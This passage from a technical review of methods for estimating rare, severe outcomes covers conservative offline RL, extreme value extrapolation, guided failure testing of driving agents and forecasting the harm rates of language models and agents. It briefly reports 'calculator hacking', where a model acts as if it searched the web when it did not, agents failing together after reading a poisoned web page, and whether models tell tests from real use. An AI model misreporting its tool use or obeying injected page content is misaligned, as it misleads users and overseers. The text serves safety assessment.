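One response to scarce data is pessimism, deliberately reporting a lower return where the log provides less evidence. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to each update of a quantile model. The penalty lowers every quantile for a given state and action by the same amount, and can be larger for actions that are rare in the log. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, all the estimated quantiles are below the true ones with high probability. The estimated mean and CVaR are then also below their true values, so they can serve as lower bounds.

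The proof requires a finite problem and a log that contains every action for each state it includes. It also requires that the density of returns never fall below some positive minimum, which again excludes the fast action.

Iwaki and Osogami argue that lowering all quantiles equally is too cautious in the middle of the distribution. They train ten models and lower each quantile in proportion to how much the models' estimates of it differ, so the tails usually fall further. On a simulated inventory task with ten random seeds, they report more stable learning than with the method of Ma and colleagues, and a better final mean and CVaR at 10%. But this correction can account only for outcomes that at least some of the models predict. If the log contains no accident, all ten models may predict that accidents don't happen, and the correction at the lowest quantile will be close to zero.

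Pessimism is most useful when someone is choosing a policy, because a penalty on poorly supported actions counteracts the tendency to pick policies with overestimated values. In a simulated navigation task, Ma and colleagues trained a policy on data from an agent that ignored risk. Over 100 test episodes, the original agent spent 94 time steps in a dangerous region and had a CVaR at 10% of −49.9. The new policy spent none there and had a CVaR of −14.7, although its median return was slightly lower. (A hundred clean episodes still leave a 3% limit on the chance of entering the region.)

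For a safety assessor, a policy that passes a limit on harm even with a pessimistic estimate has passed a demanding test, provided the assumptions hold. If it fails, the assessor can't tell whether the policy is dangerous or the data are thin. The size of the gap can also vary from one dataset to another. For a simulated walking robot, Ma and colleagues compared the estimated mean return with the average from actual runs:

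| Training data | Actual mean return | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert agents | 370 | 39.7 |
| Medium agent | 240.2 | 55.7 |
| Medium agent's training history | 127.1 | 97.6 |

Ranking the three policies by their estimates would have reversed their true order. In a version of the task with random damage to the robot, the policy trained on medium and expert data had an actual CVaR at 10% of 265.3, but its estimate was −127.8.

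Small penalties also accumulate over many steps. Lowering the quantiles by 1 point at every update lowers the final estimate by $1/(1-\gamma)$ points, or 100 points when $\gamma = 0.99$. Ma and colleagues chose the size of their penalty by running policies in the environment, which an assessor may not be able to do before approving a policy.

### Extrapolating past the worst observed loss

Extreme value theory uses the shape of the observed tail to estimate the probability of outcomes worse than any in the log. Its formulas usually describe the upper tail, so working with a loss $L$, the negative of the return, is easiest.

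1. Choose a threshold $u$ that only the worst few percent of episodes exceed.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed $u$:

$$\Pr(L - u > y \mid L > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

3. Multiply by the share of episodes above $u$, and evaluate the result at the larger loss of interest.

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$, the extreme value index, sets how heavy the tail is. The probability of a loss falls as a power of its size when $\xi$ is positive, and losses have a maximum when $\xi$ is negative.

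As an example, suppose collisions vary in severity, and 200 of 10,000 logged episodes have a loss above 20. The fit gives $\sigma = 10$ and $\xi = 0.25$, and no loss in the log exceeds 300. The estimated probability of such a loss is

$$0.02 \times \left(1 + \frac{0.25 \times 280}{10}\right)^{-4} = \frac{0.02}{8^4} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about one in 205,000 episodes. The $3/n$ rule gives a limit of only one in 3,300 from the same log. The extrapolation goes so much further because it assumes that the tail keeps its shape.

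The result is sensitive to $\xi$. With 200 losses above the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.09, so values of 0.1 and 0.4 are both plausible. If we refit $\sigma$ for each value, the estimated probability is about one in 14 million at $\xi = 0.1$ and about one in 35,000 at $\xi = 0.4$. An analyst should report that range along with the single estimate.

The choice of threshold also matters. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that a threshold too far out leaves few observations and a noisy estimate, while one too close in includes ordinary outcomes that do not follow the tail formula. A common approach is to plot the estimate for many thresholds and use the first stretch where it is stable.

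### Extreme outcomes under a changed treatment

Deuber and colleagues extend this kind of extrapolation to a choice between two treatments, using data in which people's characteristics influenced which treatment they received. For heavy-tailed outcomes, they start from a quantile that the data can support, with a probability $\tau$ of exceeding it, and extend it to a much smaller probability $p$:

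$$q(1-p) \approx q(1-\tau) \left(\frac{\tau}{p}\right)^{\xi}$$

They estimate both $q(1-\tau)$ and $\xi$ after weighting each treated person by one over the probability of treatment, which is the importance weight for a one-step policy that always treats. The same calculation for untreated people gives the other extreme quantile, and the difference between the two quantiles is the treatment's effect on the worst cases.

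One of their simulations, with a single sample and no treatment, used 1,000 draws from a Fréchet distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, with $\xi = 1/3$. Its 90% quantile is 2.12. The formula multiplies this by $1000^{1/3} = 10$ to estimate the value that only one draw in 10,000 exceeds, giving 21.2. The true value is 21.5, while the largest of 1,000 draws averages only 13.5. In the simulation, Deuber and colleagues had to estimate $\xi$, and they found that the extrapolation was still approximately unbiased, but ordinary sample quantiles were strongly biased this far into the tail.

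The multiplication has a flaw that matters for returns, where the zero point is often arbitrary. If every outcome rises by 10, the true extreme value becomes 31.5. The formula gives $12.12 \times 10 = 121$, even with the correct $\xi$. The estimator of $\xi$ that Deuber and colleagues use also changes when every outcome shifts. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, fix both problems. They estimate $\xi$ from differences between outcomes, and extrapolate from the gap between two observable quantiles:

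$$q(1-p) \approx q(1-a) + \big[q(1-b) - q(1-a)\big]\, \frac{(a/p)^{\xi} - 1}{(a/b)^{\xi} - 1}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.0125$, this gives 21.8 for the original outcomes and 31.8 for the shifted ones. In simulations, Yu and colleagues' estimates stayed stable as the shift grew, while the earlier method's drifted.

Both methods assume coverage and no hidden confounders, and their theory applies only to a single choice between two treatments. Extending it to long episodes would take more work, and the large weights there would leave even fewer useful observations in the tail.

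### How a new kind of failure breaks the fit

Extrapolation assumes that unseen disasters are larger versions of the accidents in the log. In the collision example, suppose a software fault also disables the brakes once in 50,000 episodes, causing a loss of 500. A log of 10,000 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no such event. The fitted tail gives a probability of about one in 1.4 million for losses of 500 or more, but the fault alone makes them almost 30 times as common. No check of the fit against the 200 observed collisions would reveal this underestimate, because the fault is unrelated to ordinary collisions.

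The fast action is another case where extrapolation fails. Its accidents are all equally severe and it has no near misses, so a log without an accident contains no extreme outcomes to fit a tail to. Extreme value theory is better suited to quantities such as impact speed or overdose size, where mild and severe cases share a cause. Even for these quantities, new equipment or a new policy can introduce a cause that is absent from the old data.

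### Sampling hard cases on purpose

Testers who can choose the starting situations can collect more informative data by testing hard cases more often than they occur in use. They then give each result an importance weight of $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in use and $q(x)$ is how often the testers choose it. A well-designed test, unlike a log from careful drivers, has frequent failures, most of them with small weights.

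Uesato and colleagues show that the best $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure in situation $x$. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, with a failure rate of 1%, and the rest have a failure rate of one in a million. The square-root rule assigns about half of the tests to the hard situations and matches the precision of random testing with about 1/26 as many tests. Making $q(x)$ proportional to $p(x)f(x)$ assigns 99% of the tests to hard situations but needs as many tests as random testing for the same precision, because failures in easy situations then appear rarely but have a weight of about 100, which makes the estimate noisy.

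Testers don't know $f$ in advance, so Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict it from failures recorded while the agent was still learning, when it failed more often. They tested this on a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and a simulated humanoid, where it meant falling over. The search figures are medians over five agents. Estimating the rate means getting within a factor of three of the true value with 95% probability.

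| Task | Random testing | Guided testing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 198 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

Guided testing helps less with estimating a failure rate than with finding a single failure, because the tests have to cover every type of failure that contributes much to the rate. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The agent chosen through guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen through random testing.

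The approach depends on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the model predicts too low a chance of failure in some situations, testers will seldom try them, and a limited test will often underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) controls the surrounding traffic as well as the starting situation. Most simulated vehicles behave as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A neural network learns how often to do this to minimise noise in the weighted crash estimate. Almost all moments on the road carry no risk and provide no useful training signal about crashes, so the method removes them from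 training and links the critical moments together. In one experiment, it removed 99.3% of time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed about once in 6.3 million ordinary 400-metre drives. Estimating that rate to within 30% (with 90% confidence) took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 in the trained traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100-fold. For 25-kilometre trips on a three-lane highway, the speed-up was about 940-fold. The weighted results also reproduced the frequencies of different crash types and the distribution of impact speeds, so the method can estimate how severe crashes are as well as how often they occur.

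Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer fed it virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. With so few tests, a type of crash that the trained traffic seldom provokes could be missing from both the estimate and its margin of error.

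The estimate is unbiased if the test traffic can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can, which is another form of the coverage condition. But the ordinary traffic here is itself a simulation, built from recorded driving. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather and other conditions to future work. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) still describes real critical events as rare and expensive to collect. Without such data, testers cannot check whether a simulator includes the dangers that matter. If a simulator leaves out ice, for example, faster testing only makes the estimated crash rate on dry roads more precise.

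## Can these methods assess language models and AI agents?

When a developer plans to replace one language model with another, predicting the new model's outcomes from a log of the old model's answers is an off-policy problem. The prompt or task is the situation, the text or tool calls are the actions, the old model is the behaviour policy and the new model is the target policy. The return can be the negative of a harm score that runs from 0 (harmless) to 100, so that harm stays in the lower tail.

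In some ways, these methods suit language models better than they suit medicine or driving. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so a developer can record exact action probabilities. Logs can hold millions of conversations. The developer can also run the new model on old prompts, whereas a hospital can't try a new protocol on past patients. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) points out that generating text is cheap but trustworthy grading is expensive.

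Other parts of these methods fit language models and agents badly. The number of possible answers is enormous, and outside users of a commercial model often cannot see its probabilities. Logs seldom contain a harm score, so a person or another model has to assign one. An agent's tool calls change files, accounts and websites, and a text log does not reproduce those changes. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) addresses the problem that the choice of model in a log may depend on the task. If users send their hardest tasks to the stronger model, its logged outcomes can look worse for that reason alone.

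### Why weighting whole answers fails

Suppose that at each of 300 tokens the old model chooses between two words with equal probability, while the new model chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each token then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the mean squared weight per token is 1.04. For the whole answer it is

$$1.04^{300} \approx 129{,}000$$

A log of a million answers is therefore about as informative as eight answers from the new model. For the effective sample size to be even a tenth of the log's size, the new model's two probabilities could be no further apart than about 54% and 46%.

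Landesberg and Narayan tried such weights on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They compared five policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful. Even for a copy of the logging model, where every weight should be 1, the effective sample size was only 26% of the log, because the recomputed token probabilities were unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% in the worst cases, but the estimates still put two policies in the right order only 47% of the time. A high effective sample size doesn't show that the weights are right, because setting every weight to 1 gives 100% and just returns the logging model's average.

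The paper attributes the 24- to 61-fold loss it reports to poor coverage. Only 19% to 49% of logged answers fell in the region that contains 90% of the new policy's answers, and the paper advises against relying on logs when this share is below 70%. But by the paper's own formula, these shares raise the standard error by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1. Most of the loss appears to come from uneven weights within the region.

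Agents have the same problem over many turns. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured importance weights that spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four tasks, including web shopping and answering questions from documents. Plain importance sampling ranked agents worse than chance, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 across six comparisons.

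### Using one model's log to assess another

Liu and colleagues replace the weights with a learned simulator. They train it on the old agent's runs to predict what the environment returns after each action, then let the new agent act inside it. The average rank correlation between estimated and real results was 0.82. The test was fairly easy, since five of the six comparisons involved only five versions of one agent, which differed only in how often they acted at random. It also measured only how well the method ranked agents by average reward.

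Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, reuse human labels. People have graded the old model's answers, and an automated judge grades both models' answers. The estimate for the new model is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(g_i - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

where $\hat g$ is the judge's score, $g_i$ is the human label, $\tilde z_j$ is one of the new model's answers and $z_i$ one of the old model's. This has the form of the doubly robust estimator, but the weights come from similarity of meaning. In the basic version, $w_i$ is the share of the new model's answers that lie closest to the old answer $z_i$ in a numerical representation of the text. Nobody needs to know any token probabilities.

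On Chatbot Arena data, with GPT-4 as the new model, the method's estimated win rate had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.088 for a doubly robust estimator with estimated weights and 0.153 for a much larger judge without correction. The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on answers with similar representations. This is risky for rare harm because a safe instruction and a dangerous one may differ by a single word. Liu and colleagues avoid ready-made representations for a related reason, which is that texts differing only in a negation can lie close together in them.

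For chat models, the most direct approach is to keep the old prompts and generate new answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They cut each conversation at a randomly chosen user message, had the new model generate the next reply, and used an automated grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to real traffic. The new model classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

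The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the later rates, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91 over 60 comparisons. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecast was right about the direction 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

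Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the test system and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. That remaining error comes from using conversations in which the old model had written the earlier replies.

All three designs estimate averages or rates. Almost no published work uses one language model's log to estimate the CVaR or an extreme quantile of another's harm. The tail measures that do appear describe the model that produced the answers. *SHARP* (2026), for example, ranks models by the mean harm score over their worst 5% of prompts, and *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies conformal methods to tail risk.

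### Forecasting rare behaviour of the same model

Related research estimates how often one fixed model will misbehave at a scale too large to test. Like off-policy evaluation, it has to deal with rare events, but it doesn't involve a change of policy.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrow case of the problem, estimating the probability that a random input makes the model produce one particular token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that do so, and fails if it cannot find any. Their alternative fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates the probability from it. The method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so $n$ inputs give $n^2$ combinations. This treats the parts as independent when they may only be uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events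 in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this assumption as a source of bias for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small evaluations to deployment scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they measure the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They can do this even when no sampled answer shows it. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ among $n$ prompts grows linearly with $\log n$, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger $n$.

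Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

The main test used prompts asking Anthropic's Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which treated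 the scores as normally distributed, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, so it does not cover attackers who adapt.

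Measuring $p$ by sampling whole answers takes many samples when harm is rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with importance sampling from an unsafe copy of the model, made by altering its internal activations. The copy can write only the opening tokens, and the original model writes the rest. Every later ratio is then exactly 1, so long answers do not make the weights extreme. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The technique uses a second model's output, as evaluation from an old model's log does, but here testers build the second model to stay close to the target.

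Their results also show that testing each request only once can miss most of the harmful requests a model will eventually answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. For one request, innocent rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues used some of the reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the rest, with good results. Because they split the requests at random, versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes the forecast easier than one for new requests.

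### Errors of automated graders

When harm is rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a grader catches 80% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It will flag about 100 of every 100,000 conversations, and on average fewer than one of those will be harmful. False alarms can distort CVaR just as badly. If a grader gives 1% of harmless answers a harm score of 80, a completely harmless model will have an estimated CVaR of −80 at the 1% level.

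People can review the flagged conversations and remove the false alarms, but missed harm is harder to find. Reviewing 3,000 unflagged conversations without finding any harm gives an upper limit of 0.1%, which is 100 times the true rate in this example.

A grader's errors can also differ between the old model and the new one, for instance because it gives long answers higher scores. Landesberg and Narayan found that 95% confidence intervals computed from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. Calibrating the judge against a small set of trusted labels, and including the uncertainty of that calibration, raised coverage to about 95%. They then check each new policy by comparing the calibrated scores with trusted labels on a small sample of its answers. The unhelpful policy failed this check, with an average difference of −0.31. The trusted labels in this experiment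 came from GPT-5, so the results show agreement with a stronger model, not with people. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that a policy can pass the check on average even when the judge is badly wrong in the tail.

The forecasts of Williams and colleagues have a similar limit. Both the forecast and the later rate rely on the same grader, so their agreement shows that the method predicts what the grader will flag. Neither figure includes harm that the grader misses.

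### Failures that happen together

Copies of a model share their weights, instructions and tools, so one cause can make many of them fail. Suppose 1,000 agents work each day, and each has a 0.1% chance of a harmful failure. If they fail independently, the worst 0.1% of days have about six failures each. If instead every failure comes from a poisoned web page that all the agents read on one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure per day, but all 1,000 agents fail on the worst 0.1% of days. An operator concerned about such days should treat each day as one episode, which means a log of a million runs contains only 1,000 episodes.

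Repeated runs of one task are also related. If $m$ runs of each task have a correlation of $r$ between their outcomes, the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

If 100 tasks are run 100 times each and the outcomes within a task have a correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 480 independent runs. Landesberg and Narayan account for this correlation by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers when they compute intervals. An analyst can likewise resample whole tasks, users or days, depending on which grouping's runs are most likely to share a cause.

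Changes over time have a similar effect. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases. They note that changes to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, may explain part of this. A log from a single week can therefore give a narrow interval around an unrepresentative rate.

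### Long tasks with few completed runs

An agent may need hours and hundreds of tool calls for one task, so a test may produce only a few dozen runs. After 60 runs without harm, the upper limit on the probability of harm is still 5%.

Unfinished runs make this worse. If 50 of 60 runs finish without harm and 10 run out of time, dropping the 10 gives an upper limit of about 6% on the rate of harm, while counting them all as harmful gives 27%. The 27% may be far too high, but dropping the unfinished runs is hard to justify because the longest runs have the most opportunities for late harm.

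Single-step methods can combine parts of different runs, but they help less with AI agents than with small problems. This is because an agent's state includes all the text it has read and written so far, and two long runs almost never have the same text. A learned summary of the text can make runs comparable, but it may leave out the detail that makes a later action dangerous.

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to start from the middle of recorded runs. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 internal coding runs at OpenAI. A language model simulated the tools, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Another model then tried to distinguish real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had this extra information,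 close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 11.6% of the time when it did not. This shows that the simulated tools looked realistic to one model over one turn, but not whether small differences accumulate over a long task.

### A deployment rule based on a tail bound

A simple rule would be to approve a model only if an upper confidence limit on its probability of serious harm is below a fixed threshold. The developer has to define serious harm and set the threshold and the rule's failure rate before seeing any results.

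The operator can set the threshold from the number of harmful events it would tolerate. If the model will handle a million conversations before the next review and the operator accepts an average of at most 100 seriously harmful ones, the threshold is one in 10,000. If the operator accepts an average of at most 0.01 catastrophes over the same period, the threshold is one in 100 million. Approval would then require 300 million tests without a catastrophe, so no realistic sample could justify it under this rule.

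The failure rate is the chance of approving a model whose true rate is exactly at the threshold. With a failure rate of 5% and a threshold of one in 10,000, the developer can choose among test plans such as these:

| Harmful conversations allowed | Test conversations | Chance of approving a model at a third of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 37% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 65% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 86% |
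| 10 | 170,000 | 97% |

All four plans protect equally well against passing a model at the threshold. The smallest test usually rejects a model that is three times safer than required, which could tempt a developer to keep retesting. If five versions are tested and all are at the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. The developer should therefore divide the 5% allowed chance of wrongly passing a model among all planned attempts, and also among categories of harm if each needs its own guarantee. With 20 categories, the number of clean conversations needed rises from 30,000 to 60,000.

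These limits cover only sampling error, so the test threshold has to be stricter than the threshold for real use. If graders and reviewers together catch at least 80% of harmful conversations, and real rates can be up to five times the simulated ones, the test threshold is $0.0001 \times 0.8 / 5$, or 1.6 in 100,000. Meeting it takes about 190,000 clean conversations. Replacing the factor of five with the 21-fold error from the calculator case raises that to about 790,000.

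CVaR can account for the severity of harm. When less than a fraction $\alpha$ of conversations cause any harm, CVaR at level $\alpha$ is minus the mean harm score divided by $\alpha$. Requiring CVaR at 1% to be at least −1 is then the same as limiting the mean harm score to 0.01. One conversation in 10,000 with a score of 100 would reach that limit. When harm is this rare, methods that estimate only means can be used to check a tail rule, provided the score measures harm and they can estimate its mean accurately enough.

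Some recent methods are most useful for finding lower limits on a model's risk. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches for likely harmful answers to a given prompt and proves that the probability of harm is at least a certain value. *BEAVER* (2025) calls a prompt risky if the probability of a bad answer exceeds a threshold, then bounds the share of risky prompts. For each of five models, it showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of a set of adversarial prompts had more than a 10% chance of revealing a leaked e-mail address. Such a result can justify rejecting a model, but approval requires an upper limit on risk, so a low lower limit isn't enough.

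A developer can first release a model that passes to a small share of users. If the threshold is one in 10,000, a model that meets it would cause at most one seriously harmful event on average in a first stage of 10,000 conversations. The data from that stage come from real use of the new model, so the developer doesn't need to allow for differences between simulation and use. If the developer checks the limit again after each stage, the 5% has to be divided among the checks.
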